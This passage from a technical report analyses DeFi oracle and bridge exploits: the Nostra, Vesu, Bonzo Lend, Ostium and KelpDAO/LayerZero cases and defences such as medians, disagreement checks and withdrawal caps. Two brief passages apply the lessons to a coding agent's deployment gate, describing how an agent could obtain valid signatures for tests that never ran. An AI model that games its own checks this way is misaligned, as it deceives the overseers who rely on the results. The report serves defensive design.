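(*n* − *f*) + (*n* − *f*) − *n* = *n* − 2*f*

nodes in common among those they heard from. If all the nodes in common are dishonest, they can tell the two honest nodes different things, and the two may settle on different values. To rule this out, at least one of them must be honest, so *n* − 2*f* must be at least *f* + 1. That gives *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1.

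With three nodes, one of them dishonest, each honest node has to act after hearing from two, counting itself. If messages between the two honest nodes are late, the dishonest node can tell one of them $100 and the other $10,000, and neither can notice. With four nodes, one of them dishonest, each honest node waits for three, and any two groups of three share at least two members. At least one of those shared members is honest and gives both nodes the same answer.

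A network of 3*f* + 1 nodes can always collect 2*f* + 1 reports even if *f* nodes stay silent, and 2*f* + 1 reports are enough for a safe median. The *DORA Whitepaper* from Supra, another oracle company, describes this arrangement. The nodes agree on a set of 2*f* + 1 values, and one node acting as leader sends the set to the blockchain. If the leader fails to do so in time, the other nodes replace it.

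Some networks apply the same proportions to their validators, the computers that maintain the blockchain. According to Zellic's security review *Astria Oracle*, two thirds of Astria's validators must agree on a price before it counts as valid, and the system calculates prices with a median.

### How Chainlink, Pyth and Pragma combine prices

Chainlink combines prices at three levels. First, commercial data companies each merge trades from many exchanges into one price. Each node then takes the median of several companies' prices, which, Chainlink writes, reduces the effect of outliers and outages. Finally, the network takes the median of its nodes' answers. Some of Chainlink's larger feeds have had 31 nodes, which fits *f* = 10 (3 × 10 + 1 = 31). With that setting, the contract requires at least 21 answers before it accepts a median.

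Layers of medians are convenient, but they tolerate fewer false values than a single median over the same sources. Goldberg's *Oracle Risk and Security Standards* lists another oracle, Chronicle, as also using a "median of medians". Suppose three nodes each read three sources, and all nine sources are different. An attacker who falsifies two of the sources behind one node controls that node's median, and doing the same to a second node controls the final answer. The attacker therefore needs only four false sources out of nine, which a single median over all nine would withstand.

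Each of Pyth's publishers, mostly exchanges and trading firms, submits a price and a margin of uncertainty. Pyth treats each submission as three votes: the price, the price plus the margin and the price minus the margin. If three publishers report $100, $101 and $10,000, each with a $1 margin, the combined price is the median of the nine votes, $101. Pyth also publishes an uncertainty figure for the combined price that reflects the spread of the votes, and here it would be $9,898. A gate that reads only the price still gets a sensible number, but it needs the uncertainty figure to detect that something is wrong with the reports.

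Pragma separates *sources*, the places where prices originate, from *publishers*, the organisations that report them. According to a RareSkills programming tutorial, Pragma takes the median of the prices that publishers report for each source, and the lender's contract then specifies how to combine the sources, for example by a median, a mean or a time-weighted average.

The first step protects against a dishonest publisher. If three publishers report the price on one exchange and one of them makes a number up, the median is still the price the other two reported. But if the exchange shows a false price, three honest publishers will all report it, and their median will be that false price. Only the second step can correct for a false source, and it needs at least three sources to do so. The Nostra loss appears to have come from a false source, so more publishers watching GeckoTerminal would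 not have helped.

Pragma returns each price with the number of sources and the time of the last update, so a lender can refuse a price based on too few reports or old ones. The sample contract in the tutorial keeps only the price. That is reasonable in a lesson, but a lender's contract will make these checks only if the lender adds them.

Checking the age of each quote can also make the error worse if it is the only check. At Nostra the correct quote was more than ten minutes older than the false one. A rule that dropped every quote older than five minutes would have removed the correct one and valued NSTR at $99 instead of about $49.50. A lender needs both an age limit and a minimum number of sources, so that the contract does not act when too few recent quotes remain.

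### Reports that share a source

The bound of 2*f* + 1 limits how many reports may be false, whatever the cause. If five reports each have an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that three or more are wrong is about 1 in 100,000. If all five copy one database that has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance is 1 in 100, even though the formula that combines the reports is the same.

Most real feeds fall somewhere between these extremes, and it is hard to know where. RareSkills gives Binance, Coinbase, OKX and Chainlink as examples of Pragma's sources. The first three are exchanges, and Chainlink's prices come from data companies that collect trades from exchanges. A false price at a major exchange could therefore count twice, once directly and once through Chainlink. The effect is small for a heavily traded currency such as ether, because many exchanges contribute to its price,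 but it could determine the reported price of a token that trades on two exchanges.

The nodes in a network can share sources too. If 31 nodes all take the median of prices from the same three data companies, an attacker who falsifies two of those prices changes every node's answer. The network would then publish a false price even if every node were honest, although it can tolerate ten dishonest nodes.

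One operator may also run several nodes or publishers under different names, or several operators may rent computers from the same cloud company. Pragma accepts reports only from publishers in a registry that its administrators control. This stops an attacker from adding a hundred publishers, but users have to trust the administrators to choose organisations that are honest and independent of each other.

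Even the published number of sources can overstate how many support a price. Zellic's *Accuracy of data returned by Rebase Denomination*, from a review of Pragma's code when Pragma was called Empiric, describes a function that prices one asset in terms of another by going through dollars. The function combined two dollar prices and reported the larger of their source counts and the later of their update times. If ten sources priced ether and one priced an obscure token, the function would report ten sources for the combined price. Zellic recommended reporting the smaller count instead.

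Automatic source selection is another weakness, because it can let outsiders choose the source. GeckoTerminal has to decide which of a token's many pools best represents its price. According to BlockSec, the liquidity reported for the new pool seems to have influenced that choice, and anyone can put money into a pool. The method is sensible for a website, where a bad choice does visitors little harm. But once a lending contract relied on the same quote, a stranger could in effect choose the source of a price on which $3.5 million depended.

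Pragma anticipated the problem in general terms when it introduced its feed for STRK, Starknet's currency. It wrote that building a price begins with selecting good publishers and sources, and that this matters especially when an asset trades in many places. A provider can set a fixed list of pools by hand, or count a pool only after many different users have traded in it for months. A fixed list needs updating because trading moves between pools, and last year's main pool may be nearly empty now.

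Better selection might not have been enough for NSTR. A token worth $550,000 in total may not have three independent markets of any depth. In that case, no aggregation method can produce a dependable price, and it is safer to lend very little against the token or refuse it as collateral.

Nostra's two sources, AVNU and GeckoTerminal, were at least independent enough to give different prices, which differed by a factor of more than 16,000. The gap showed that one price was badly wrong, though not which one, and taking the midpoint discarded that information.

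### 47 wrongful liquidations at Vesu

On September 4, thirteen days before Nostra's announcement, wrong prices from Pragma had caused losses at Vesu, another Starknet lending service. According to Whale Alert's *Vesu says faulty Pragma oracle caused $3 million in abnormal liquidations* (2026), Pragma briefly supplied incorrect prices, and 47 loans involving about $3 million in collateral went into liquidation across several lending pools. Vesu said its contracts had worked as intended and it was working with Pragma and others to recover the money. This is Vesu's account, and it doesn't include a cause for the wrong prices or any sign that somebody planned them.

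A liquidation can do harm without an attacker. ChainSecurity's *VESU VesuV2 Audit* explains that in Vesu's contracts, any third party may repay the debt of an unhealthy loan and take the collateral. Many of these third parties run programs that do so automatically whenever the reported price permits.

The $3 million is the collateral affected, and the net loss to borrowers should be smaller because they keep what they borrowed. For example, the borrower from the introduction owes $700 against 1,000 tokens worth $1 each. If the feed reports $0.50 for a minute, a liquidator pays $500, ignoring fees, for tokens worth $1,000. The borrower keeps the $700 but doesn't get the tokens back when the reported price returns to $1, a net loss of $300. The lenders get back only $500 of their $700, a loss of $200, and the liquidator gains $500.

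Vesu's documented design offered better protection than a simple average of two quotes. OpenZeppelin (2025), which reviewed the design, described prices taken from the median of several data sources, with further checks possible on the number of providers and the age of the data. ChainSecurity lists settings for each asset that include a time limit, a number of sources and an aggregation method. It is not clear which settings applied to the affected pools or why the wrong prices got past them. Checks on the number and age of reports would not catch several recent reports that share an error, because they don't compare the reported values.

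Nostra and Vesu had separate contracts, staff and users, but both bought prices from Pragma, which Asymmetric Research describes as serving Starknet's main lending services. Someone who split deposits between the two to reduce risk would still have depended on Pragma for both.

### Refusing to answer when sources disagree

Detecting a false report takes fewer sources than correcting one. If at most *f* reports are false, then among any *f* + 1 reports at least one is correct. If all *f* + 1 agree, the value they give is therefore correct. If they disagree, the gate can block the action. Nostra's two quotes were enough to detect one false price. A rule that refused new loans whenever two quotes differed by more than, say, 10% would have blocked the loan.

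The cost is that one false or missing report is then enough to stop the service. With more sources, a designer can choose how many must agree:

| Sources that must agree | False reports the gate can withstand | False or missing reports that make it refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 of 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 4 | 1 |

Requiring all five sources to agree, instead of three of the five, means an attacker needs five false reports rather than three, but it lets a single faulty source halt everything. An attacker may want that halt, or may silence honest sources to get past a check that accepts whichever reports arrive.

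A halted price feed also harms lenders and their users. Asymmetric Research found a flaw, since fixed, that could have shut down Pragma's main feeds. It concluded that lenders would have been unable to calculate whether loans were still covered or to liquidate those that were not, so bad debts would have grown and some users could not have withdrawn their money. Honest sources disagree most when prices move fast, because some update sooner than others. A check that requires close agreement is therefore most likely to block liquidations in a crash, when lenders most need them.

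The allowed difference can vary by action. It can be fairly generous for new loans, since the 70% rule already leaves a margin for error, but liquidation leaves much less room for error. If the example borrower's tokens really trade at $0.90, a report only 3% too low falls below the threshold of $0.875 and forces a sale. One option when sources disagree is to wait a few minutes and check the prices again before liquidating. If the wrong prices at Vesu were as brief as Vesu said, waiting might have prevented many of the 47 liquidations. In a real crash, though, the delay would cost the lenders money.

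Some actions can continue without any price. Repaying a loan or adding collateral only makes the lender safer, so a gate need not block either when prices disagree. Money On Chain, a service that issues tokens against bitcoin, imposed a fairly narrow halt in April 2026, pressing its "Panic Button" after it found a critical flaw in its oracle system that no one had yet exploited. According to Money On Chain's *Panic Button Activation Incident Report* (2026), people could no longer create or redeem two of its tokens through the service, but they could still transfer them and trade them on exchanges, and no funds were lost. Nostra's halt was much broader, came after the money had gone, and also stopped innocent depositors from withdrawing.

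The deployment gate can make the same mistake when it counts its evidence. Suppose it allows a release only if three security scanners find no serious vulnerability. If all three look up known flaws in the same database, they will all miss any flaw the database lacks. They amount to one source, even if different companies sell them. A scanner with its own records would add a second source, and so would a person who examines the code without using the database.

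## Signed price reports that were false: Bonzo Lend and Ostium, July 2026

In July 2026, two DeFi services lost about $33 million in total to attackers who made up prices and got them past the signature check between the oracle and the gate. In the earlier Mango and Nostra cases, the prices were distorted but came from real exchanges. At Bonzo Lend, a lending service on the Hedera network, the check accepted a report that nobody had signed. At Ostium, a trading service on Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum, the reports had valid signatures but false prices.

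### What a digital signature proves

A signer has two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may see. Software uses the private key to compute a signature for a specific message, and anyone can check that signature with the public key.

Supra, the oracle that Bonzo used, relies on a kind of signature called BLS, and ordinary multiplication gives a fair idea of how it works. Let *k* be the private key and *g* a fixed number that everyone knows. The public key is *K* = *k* × *g*, and the signature on a message *m* is *s* = *k* × *m*. Someone who doesn't know *k* can still test whether

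*s* × *g* = *m* × *K*,

because with a genuine signature both sides equal *k* × *m* × *g*. If *k* = 7, *g* = 2 and *m* = 5, the public key is 14, the signature is 35 and both sides come to 70. If someone changes the message to 6 and keeps the old signature, the right side becomes 84 and the check fails. With numbers this simple, anyone could find the private key by dividing 14 by 2. Real systems use points on a curve instead, for which nobody knows a practical way to do that division.

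A successful signature check shows that somebody who could use the private key approved exactly this message. A price of $1 would pass as easily as a price of $100, so the check gives no evidence about which is right. QuillAudits' *Ostium $23.75M Price Report Signer Compromise Exploit (Explained)* (2026), an analysis by a security company, concludes that a signature proves only who signed a report. Strictly, a signature identifies only the key, not the person using it, so nobody can distinguish the owner's signatures from those of a thief with a copy of the key.

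### Bonzo Lend: a signature made of zeros

Bonzo took the price of SAUCE, a token on Hedera, from a contract that Supra ran there. Anyone could submit a new price to that contract, as long as the update carried the signature of Supra's committee of reporters. A Supra verifier checked the signature before the contract stored the price, and Bonzo then read whatever price was stored.

On July 11 someone deposited 250 SAUCE, worth about $3, and submitted a price update that overstated the token's price by a factor of roughly a trillion. Within seconds the same account borrowed 6.63 million USDC, a token meant to be worth one dollar, and 34.5 million units of Hedera's own currency. Bonzo's preliminary report valued the loans at about $9.05 million, according to The Block's *Hedera lending protocol Bonzo Lend hit for $9 million* (2026). At the false price the deposit was valued at trillions of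 dollars, so no ordinary collateral limit would have limited the loans.

The signature on the update was all zeros. The update also referred to a committee for which Supra had no key on record, and the verifier used zero in place of the missing key. With *s* = 0 and *K* = 0, the equation above becomes 0 = 0 for every possible message. BlockSec's *~$36M Lost* (2026) puts the fault in the verifier. The program that tested the equation gave the correct answer, but the verifier should have rejected the zero signature and the missing key before running it.

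In the introduction's terms, Bonzo's lending gate applied a sound rule to a false fact. Supra's verifier was also a gate, since it decided who could write a price, and its rule was bad. It should have refused when a key was missing, but it in effect failed open.

The same mistake can occur without advanced cryptography. *State divergence enables unauthorized access* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes an access check in other blockchain software that relied on an outdated record of a token's supply. The record was always zero, so a newcomer whose own figure was also zero passed the check. Trail of Bits recommends that authorisation checks fail by default, so that someone who has supplied nothing is refused.

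Rekt's *Bonzo Finance* lists three checks that Supra has since added, based on the company's post-mortem. The verifier now confirms that the committee exists, rejects keys and signatures of zero, and confirms that all other keys and signatures are valid points on the curve. Supra wrote that rejecting zeros "alone would have prevented this attack".

Supra's chief executive, Joshua Tobkin, said the flawed code had been publicly visible for two years and suggested that an attacker using AI had found the flaw. The remarks Rekt quotes include no evidence that AI was used. A simpler explanation for the delay is that few people were looking for flaws in the code. Rekt found no audit that covered this verifier, and Bonzo's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, excluded other companies' contracts.

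The false price lasted about 45 minutes, until Supra's next regular update replaced it, and Bonzo halted lending five minutes later. Before the halt, a second account borrowed about $1 million. Its owner contacted Bonzo, claimed to be protecting the money and promised to return it. Supra publicly offered the main attacker $100,000 and a job for returning the rest of the money. On July 16 the Bonzo Finance Foundation announced it would fund a full recovery for affected users with support from the Hedera Foundation, as QuillAudits' *Bonzo Finance $9.05M Oracle Verifier Zero-Signature Exploit (Explained)* (2026) reports.

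### Ostium: valid signatures on false Bitcoin prices

Ostium offers perpetual futures on currencies, commodities, shares and cryptocurrencies. Eisenberg used the same type of contract at Mango. A shared vault pays traders who win, and other users fund it by depositing USDC in the hope of a return. Gold and shares have no deep market on a blockchain, so Ostium built a pull system, in which an automated service called a forwarder delivers each signed price when a trade needs it.

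On July 15 someone opened a position on Bitcoin at a delivered price of exactly $5,000 and closed it at about $60,000 within a single transaction. Without borrowing, $1,000 staked at the first price would have become $12,000 at the second. Sawinyh (2026) read both prices from the blockchain's records that day and reports in *The Ostium Exploit* that about 1,000 USDC went into the largest transaction and $11.86 million came out. Halborn's *Explained*, from another security company, treats the closing price as real, which would mean that only the opening price was false. Seven other transactions brought the total to $23.75 million, and all eight took place within about five and a half minutes.

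Almost any outside comparison would have shown that a Bitcoin price of $5,000 was false, but Ostium's contracts made no such comparison. QuillAudits found that the contracts accepted a price if it had a valid signature from one authorised signer, with no limit on how far it could differ from recent prices.

The Block's *Ostium blames off-chain breach for $24 million exploit* (2026) summarises the post-mortem Ostium published on July 29. The company said someone with unauthorised access to its systems outside the blockchain had submitted fraudulent Bitcoin prices through delivery paths that its contracts already recognised. It found no evidence of a flaw in the contracts' logic or a breach of the keys that govern them.

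The attacker did not reach traders' collateral, which the company kept in separate contracts. The vault's depositors bore the loss. Ostium moved its operations to a new environment with updated security controls and resumed trading on July 23, with open positions revalued at the live price. At the end of July it was still completing a recovery plan for the depositors. It had earlier said it intended to contribute some of its own money.

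### Did someone steal a signing key?

Outside analysts go further than Ostium has. Galaxy Research's *Ostium Left an Opening for Exploiters and $24m Went Out the Door* states that the attacker held an authorised signing key and a registered forwarder. Halborn also says a private key was "reportedly" compromised.

The blockchain doesn't show whether an intruder copied the key or made Ostium's own server sign the false price, because either would produce the same valid signature from an approved signer. On the first day, Sawinyh listed a third possibility, that the attacker had got a malicious forwarder registered. It seems unlikely that the attacker got the signer, at least, approved in a similar way, because the company had approved it in February, five months earlier, along with three others, according to Rekt's *Ostium*.

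If an intruder copied the key, the owner can cancel it and issue another, but if the intruder controlled the server that signs, a new key on the same server would be no safer. Many companies keep keys in a hardware security module, a device that signs messages without revealing the key. Such a device would have prevented copying, but it signs whatever an authorised program sends it, so an intruder who controls that program doesn't need a copy. Protecting a key therefore has to include controlling who can request a signature as well as who can read the key. Ostium's move to a new environment makes sense under either explanation.

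Ostium had paid for several audits, but auditors agree in advance on what they will examine. Sawinyh points out that Zellic's review in early 2024 excluded key custody and the project's infrastructure. In a second review, which ended in November 2025, Zellic warned that a compromised forwarder could cancel any order and might cause other, unlisted problems. Rekt calls this close to a preview of the attack and blames Ostium for fixing only the example Zellic gave. That is a little harsh, because cancelling orders is quite different from delivering false signed prices. Still, Ostium's bug bounty told researchers to assume forwarders were trustworthy, so a researcher who pursued the warning would have earned nothing.

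### Which defences would have worked

Since the two checks failed in different ways, a defence that would have saved one company might have done nothing for the other.

| Defence | Bonzo Lend | Ostium |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier rejects blank keys and signatures | Stops it | No effect |
| Limits on the report's date | No effect | An obstacle at most |
| Several required signers | No effect | Stops it if the breach reached too few of them |
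| Second feed, with refusal when the two disagree | Stops it | Stops it if the breach did not reach the second feed |
| Separate systems for signing and delivery | No effect | Stops it if the breach reached only one |

A signature never expires, so a contract needs to check the date inside a signed report. Otherwise someone could deliver last month's genuine price today. If the contract accepts reports up to 60 seconds old, it should test that

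0 ≤ *now* − *t* ≤ 60,

where *t* is the time in the report. Designers can forget the left half. A report dated tomorrow gives a negative age, which is certainly less than 60. The security company Blockaid said the Ostium reports bore future dates, according to The Defiant's *Ostium Halts Trading After Oracle Exploit Drains up to $18M from Vault*, and Galaxy Research agree. If so, a two-sided limit would have rejected those particular reports. But a person who can obtain a signature on any price can probably obtain one with the right date too. Date limits are a defence against the reuse of honest reports, and they do little against a dishonest signer.

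Ostium had four approved signers, and any one of them could set a price. This keeps the service running when a signer is offline, but it also gives an attacker four targets. Suppose each signer's key has an independent 1% chance of being compromised in a year. The chance that at least one is compromised is then about 3.9%. If the contract required two of the four to sign, the chance of an attacker getting enough keys would drop to about 0.06%. But as with reports that share a source, requiring more signatures or taking the median of the signers' prices doesn't help if one breach can reach every key.

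The Bonzo Lend attack shows a different limit to this defence. Supra already had a committee, but the attacker didn't need any member's signature because the verifier accepted a signature of zero instead.

Bonzo used two oracle providers for different assets. Chainlink supplied prices for USDC and Hedera's currency, and Supra alone priced SAUCE. If Bonzo had used a second feed for SAUCE and refused to lend when the two disagreed, it would have caught the trillion-fold error immediately. Averaging the two feeds, as Nostra apparently did, would have left the price half a trillion times too high. Small tokens may have no second provider, but Bitcoin has plenty of independent feeds. Zellic's *Ostium Labs*, the early audit, describes Ostium as taking each asset's price from either Chainlink or its own service, without comparing the two.

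Separating the signing of price reports from their delivery limits the damage from a breach of either. An attacker who can deliver reports but not sign them can only withhold genuine reports or choose among them. If the contract accepts reports only from approved deliverers, an attacker who can only sign has no way to use a false price. At Ostium the attacker could sign and deliver reports. At Bonzo anyone could deliver a price, so separation would have achieved nothing. Restricting delivery to Supra's own computers would have stopped this outsider, but users would then have depended on those computers to deliver prices promptly.

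QuillAudits recommends that both companies also limit how far a new price may differ from recent ones. Even a very loose limit would have blocked a price that had risen a trillionfold or fallen by 92%. But it would have protected Ostium less than those figures suggest, because an attacker who could get any price signed could have stayed within a limit of, say, 10%. With a position 50 times the size of the stake, a false rise of 10% still earns five times the stake. The limit would have made the theft slower and easier to notice, but it could also block correct prices during a real crash.

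At Ostium, the attacker began with a trial trade of $100 that made a profit of about $898, and the largest transaction followed 25 seconds later. No employee could have investigated an alert in that time, but a program could have suspended payouts after a trade that made about nine times its stake in profit. Even an automatic halt after the largest transaction would have saved half the money.

Galaxy Research opposes one version of this idea. It argues that once a service can slow or cap withdrawals, its users no longer fully control their own money, regulators can demand that it freeze accounts, and people will trade claims on the delayed funds, which creates new risks. This argument is strong when the money is a user's own deposit, but weaker for trading profits that a shared vault has not yet paid out. Ostium could have delayed unusually large winnings for an hour without touching anyone's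 collateral. Instead, it suspended all trading for eight days after the theft. New deposits to the vault stayed suspended when trading reopened, according to The Defiant's *Ostium to Reopen Trading July 23 After $23.8M Vault Exploit*.

### Proofs of a website's answer, and secure hardware

More signers and better custody of signing keys reduce the chance that an attacker can sign a false price. Another approach is to require evidence that the price came from a particular website, so that a signer can't invent it.

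An ordinary secure web connection cannot provide such evidence, because the website and the visitor share the secret key used to mark each message as authentic. The visitor could have used that key to forge a message.

With DECO, a method that researchers presented in 2020, the visitor's copy of the key exists only as two shares, one held by the visitor and one by a second party, the verifier. The visitor has to commit to the website's answer before the verifier reveals its share, so the visitor doesn't have the whole key in time to forge an answer. The visitor can afterwards prove a single fact about the answer, such as the price it contains, without revealing the rest, and the website doesn't need to change anything. A smart contract cannot be the verifier because everything it stores is public, so it could not keep its share secret. An oracle company has to take that role and sign the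 result, and the contract's users must trust the company not to collude with the visitor and to protect its signing key.

Town Crier avoids the shared-key problem by fetching the page inside a protected area of a processor, where the computer's owner should be unable to read or alter what happens. The chip signs an attestation that a particular program is running, and users can inspect that program's code. This gives more protection than a device that signs whatever it receives, because the program signs only prices it has fetched itself. An intruder on the surrounding server could stop the program or delay its reports, but could not make it sign a price of $5,000 for Bitcoin unless the program had a flaw or the chip's secrets leaked.

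In 2025, university researchers weakened the second assumption by describing three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, on the protected memory of Intel and AMD server processors. Each required physical access to the machine and equipment costing about $1,000 or less. WireTap and TEE.fail recovered keys that Intel's processors use to sign attestations. Someone with such a key can attest that an approved program is running in a protected area when it isn't, so the problem of the stolen signing key returns in the hardware. The manufacturers replied that they had not designed the chips to withstand such physical attacks. The protection may still help against an intruder who breaks in over the internet, but it helps much less when the suspect owns the computer, as can happen in oracle networks that let strangers run nodes. Users therefore have to know who has access to the machines,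 which secure hardware should have made unnecessary.

Either method might have stopped the Ostium theft, because the attacker would have needed an approved website to show Bitcoin at $5,000. Whether it would have worked depends on how much of the company's infrastructure the intruder controlled, which Ostium has not made clear. Neither method would have helped at Bonzo, where the verifier would have accepted zeros in place of the evidence, or at Nostra, where a real website apparently displayed the false price and even a perfect proof would only have confirmed that the site displayed it.

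A signed test result at the deployment gate is likewise only as trustworthy as the system that signs it is secure. If the coding agent can log in to that system, or can send it a result to sign, the gate may receive a valid signature for tests that never ran. The company should keep the signing key on a machine the agent cannot reach, and that machine should run the tests itself and sign only those results. The gate should also block a release when the signature or the key is missing.

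## A verifier shown a false copy of the blockchain: KelpDAO and LayerZero, April 2026

On April 18, 2026, a smart contract on Ethereum released 116,500 rsETH, tokens worth about $292 million, because a verifier had signed a message falsely reporting that someone had given up the same number of tokens on another blockchain. At Ostium, an intruder could get false prices signed. In this case, the signing keys stayed safe. The verifier signed what it had read, but the servers it read from had given it a false record of the other chain.

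### How a bridge decides to release tokens

KelpDAO takes deposits of ether and similar tokens, issues rsETH in return and earns rewards on the deposits. The original rsETH exists on Ethereum, but people also use it on blockchains with lower fees, such as Unichain. They move it there over a cross-chain bridge, a service that transfers tokens between blockchains.

Samiha, Rahman and Mukta (2026), in *Attack Patterns in Cross-chain Bridges*, describe how a bridge usually works. A user locks tokens in a contract on the first chain, and the bridge creates the same number of copies on the second. To get the originals back, the user destroys, or "burns", the copies, and the contract on the first chain releases the originals. Every copy is therefore backed by a locked original. If the contract releases originals without the matching copies being burned, some copies are no longer backed.

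The gate on Ethereum is therefore meant to release *n* tokens only if someone has burned *n* copies on the other chain. But a contract on Ethereum can't read data from Unichain directly, just as it can't look up a price on a website. It needs a verifier to watch Unichain and sign an attestation that the burn took place.

KelpDAO used a messaging system from the company LayerZero. Each application on that system chooses its own verifiers, and the receiving contract accepts a message only when every required verifier has signed it. KelpDAO required only one verifier. LayerZero calls a verifier a "decentralized verifier network", and this one had several signing servers, but LayerZero ran them all.

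Those servers got their information about Unichain by querying remote procedure call (RPC) nodes. A remote procedure call is a request from one program to another. An RPC node keeps a current copy of a blockchain and responds to queries about it, such as whether it contains a certain transaction and how many blocks have followed that transaction. The verifier waits for enough later blocks that the chain is unlikely to reverse the transaction, and then signs.

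### The release of 116,500 rsETH

LayerZero (2026) published its full report on May 18. An intruder, whom two security companies link to North Korea, had gained control of two of LayerZero's nodes. The altered nodes returned false answers to the verifier and correct ones to LayerZero's monitoring tools. LayerZero's earlier *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026) adds that they also gave correct answers to every other address that queried them, including the service that indexes LayerZero messages.

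The verifier also used outside providers' nodes, which the intruder didn't control. According to the May report's timeline, the intruder began overloading those nodes with traffic at 16:30 UTC. LayerZero's software switched to the two altered nodes, which were the only ones still responding. At 17:35 the contract on Ethereum received the false message with one valid attestation and released the tokens. OpenZeppelin notes that Unichain had no matching transaction.

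A single message took nearly all the rsETH in the contract. *Lessons Not Learned* (Ahmadvand, Dobaczewski and Bouzerand, 2026), a study of 72 bridge incidents, puts the contract's balance at a block before the attack at about 116,724 rsETH. The theft left the copies of rsETH on other chains almost without backing, although KelpDAO said the ether behind rsETH itself was intact. According to OpenZeppelin, the thief deposited 89,567 of the stolen tokens as collateral on Aave, a lending platform, and borrowed about $190 million in ether, leaving Aave with possible bad debts of $123 million to $230 million.

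KelpDAO paused its contracts about 46 minutes after the theft and blocked two more attempts, according to The Block's *Kelp DAO's rsETH bridge apparently exploited for roughly $292 million* (2026). KelpDAO later said that LayerZero's verifier had also signed the messages for those attempts, which were for over $100 million in total. The contract may not have been able to pay them, since Ahmadvand and colleagues found that only about 220 rsETH remained in it.

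According to LayerZero's report, the signing keys and the contract's signature check both held. Waiting for later blocks gave no protection, because nodes that can fake a burn can also fake the blocks that follow it. The protections that failed were the number of required verifiers, which was one, and whatever should have kept the intruder from tampering with the answers the verifier read.

The introduction suggests running the rule again with the true facts. With a correct record of Unichain, the verifier would have had nothing to sign and the contract would have kept the tokens, so the fault was in the data. But KelpDAO's decision to rely on a single verifier was part of the rule, and the two companies still disagree about who was responsible for that decision.

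### A monitor that got the correct answers

Although a blockchain is a public record, most programs see only what some node sends them, and a node can send different answers to different programs. The altered nodes sent the true record to the monitor and a false one to the verifier. The monitor compared the record it received with what other nodes reported, found no difference and raised no alarm. More monitors or more frequent checks would not have helped as long as the nodes could tell a monitor from the verifier.

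KelpDAO complained afterwards that LayerZero had assured it of full monitoring and alerting. The monitoring may well have run as promised, but it established only that the nodes answered the monitor correctly, not that they answered the verifier correctly.

LayerZero had the evidence it needed, but in two separate places. The monitor's accurate record of Unichain contained no burn, while the verifier had signed a message reporting one. A program that looked up every signed message in the monitor's record would have found the mismatch at once. In May, LayerZero was developing alerts of this kind, which compare the verifier's data about a chain with data from independent observers.

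An alert alone would probably have come too late, because the contract released the funds in a single transaction and KelpDAO, which reacted fairly quickly, needed 46 minutes to pause. Preventing the loss requires either finishing the comparison before the verifier signs or having the contract delay large releases after the signature arrives. The release of funds then depends on the comparison, so an attacker will try to feed it false data too, and it needs its own data source.

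### A fallback that removed the outside check

Engineers add spare nodes to keep a service running. If each of four nodes is down 1% of the time, at random, all four are down together in about one in 100 million checks. That estimate doesn't apply when an attacker chooses which nodes fail.

The outside nodes also served as a check on LayerZero's own nodes, and the fallback did not account for this. Suppose, for illustration, that a verifier has four nodes, two altered and two honest, and signs when all the nodes that respond agree. If all four respond, the honest pair contradicts the altered pair and the verifier refuses to sign. If the attacker stops the honest pair from responding, the altered pair still agree with each other, so the verifier signs.

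Now suppose the rule is that three of the four named nodes must give the same answer. If two stop responding, the verifier can't sign anything, true or false, until a third node is back. This version fails closed because the number of answers required stays fixed when nodes stop responding, rather than shrinking with the number of nodes left.

If the bridge fails closed, anyone who can overload two nodes can stop it. For most users, a few hours' delay does far less harm than losing everything in the contract, but it can be expensive for someone who needs to bring collateral across to avoid liquidation. An operator could reduce that harm by letting small transfers through on answers from fewer nodes during an outage, up to a total it can afford to lose.

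On this point, Ahmadvand and colleagues give their top grade only to bridges that require at least three node providers to agree on a message's content, and that refuse the message if the providers disagree or can't be reached. A bridge that silently falls back to whichever nodes remain gets the second-lowest grade. On May 30, six weeks after the KelpDAO theft, a bridge run by Alephium with the same weakness lost $815,000 when its fallback failed open and it accepted invented events.

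SEAL, a security group that helped coordinate the response, published *Initial Takeaways LayerZero DVN Incident* (2026). Its advice, as summarised by OpenZeppelin, includes comparing answers from several independent nodes and treating any mismatch as a possible attack. An unexplained outage among the nodes usually used for comparison should also be treated as a possible attack.

### One required verifier or two

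If KelpDAO had required a second verifier with its own nodes, that verifier would have found no burn on Unichain and would not have signed. The contract would then have rejected the message.

As with price reports that share a source, a small weakness that verifiers share can add more risk than their separate weaknesses. Suppose two verifiers each have a separate 1% chance per year of signing a false message, and there is a 0.2% chance per year of a single breach that reaches both. The chance that an attacker deceives both in a year is then about 0.21%, almost all of it from the shared breach. Ahmadvand and colleagues list four things that verifiers may share: an operator, a hosting account, a data provider and the software they use to read the other chain. Two verifiers with different blockchain addresses can still share all four.

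| What goes wrong | One required verifier | Two required verifiers |
|---|---|---|
| One verifier reads from altered nodes | False release | No release |
| Every verifier reads from the same altered nodes | False release | False release |
| One verifier is offline | No release | No release |
| A thief gets control of the bridge's settings | False release possible | False release possible |

The last row concerns the account that could change KelpDAO's verifier settings. According to LayerZero's report, a single key controlled that account. Whoever held the key could have replaced two honest verifiers with one dishonest one. LayerZero now recommends that several people approve such changes. Ahmadvand and colleagues also want a 48-hour delay before a change takes effect, so that someone has time to notice and stop it.

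Requiring both verifiers also lets an outage at either one stop the bridge, the same tradeoff as with price sources that must all agree. LayerZero and OpenZeppelin both suggest that an application run its own verifier and require its approval. A breach at an outside company is then not enough to forge a message.

None of this limits how much a forged message can take if it gets through. A cap on withdrawals does. If a contract allows an initial amount *C*, refills that allowance at a rate *r*, and stops completely after a time *t*, then the loss is at most

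*C* + *r* × *t*.

Ahmadvand and colleagues tested a cap of $1 million that refills at $1 million a day, with a stop after one hour. It would have limited the KelpDAO loss to about $1.04 million, but honest users would have needed more than nine months to withdraw everything from a bridge of that size. The study's top grade requires only a cap of 5% of the holdings per day. With that cap and KelpDAO's pause after 46 minutes, the loss would have been around $15 million, about a twentieth of the actual loss.

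### The dispute over the single verifier

LayerZero blamed KelpDAO's setup in its first statement, the day after the theft. It said that using a single verifier directly contradicted its advice to use several, and that it and others had given KelpDAO that advice. According to the May report, KelpDAO had once required two verifiers and then changed the setting to one.

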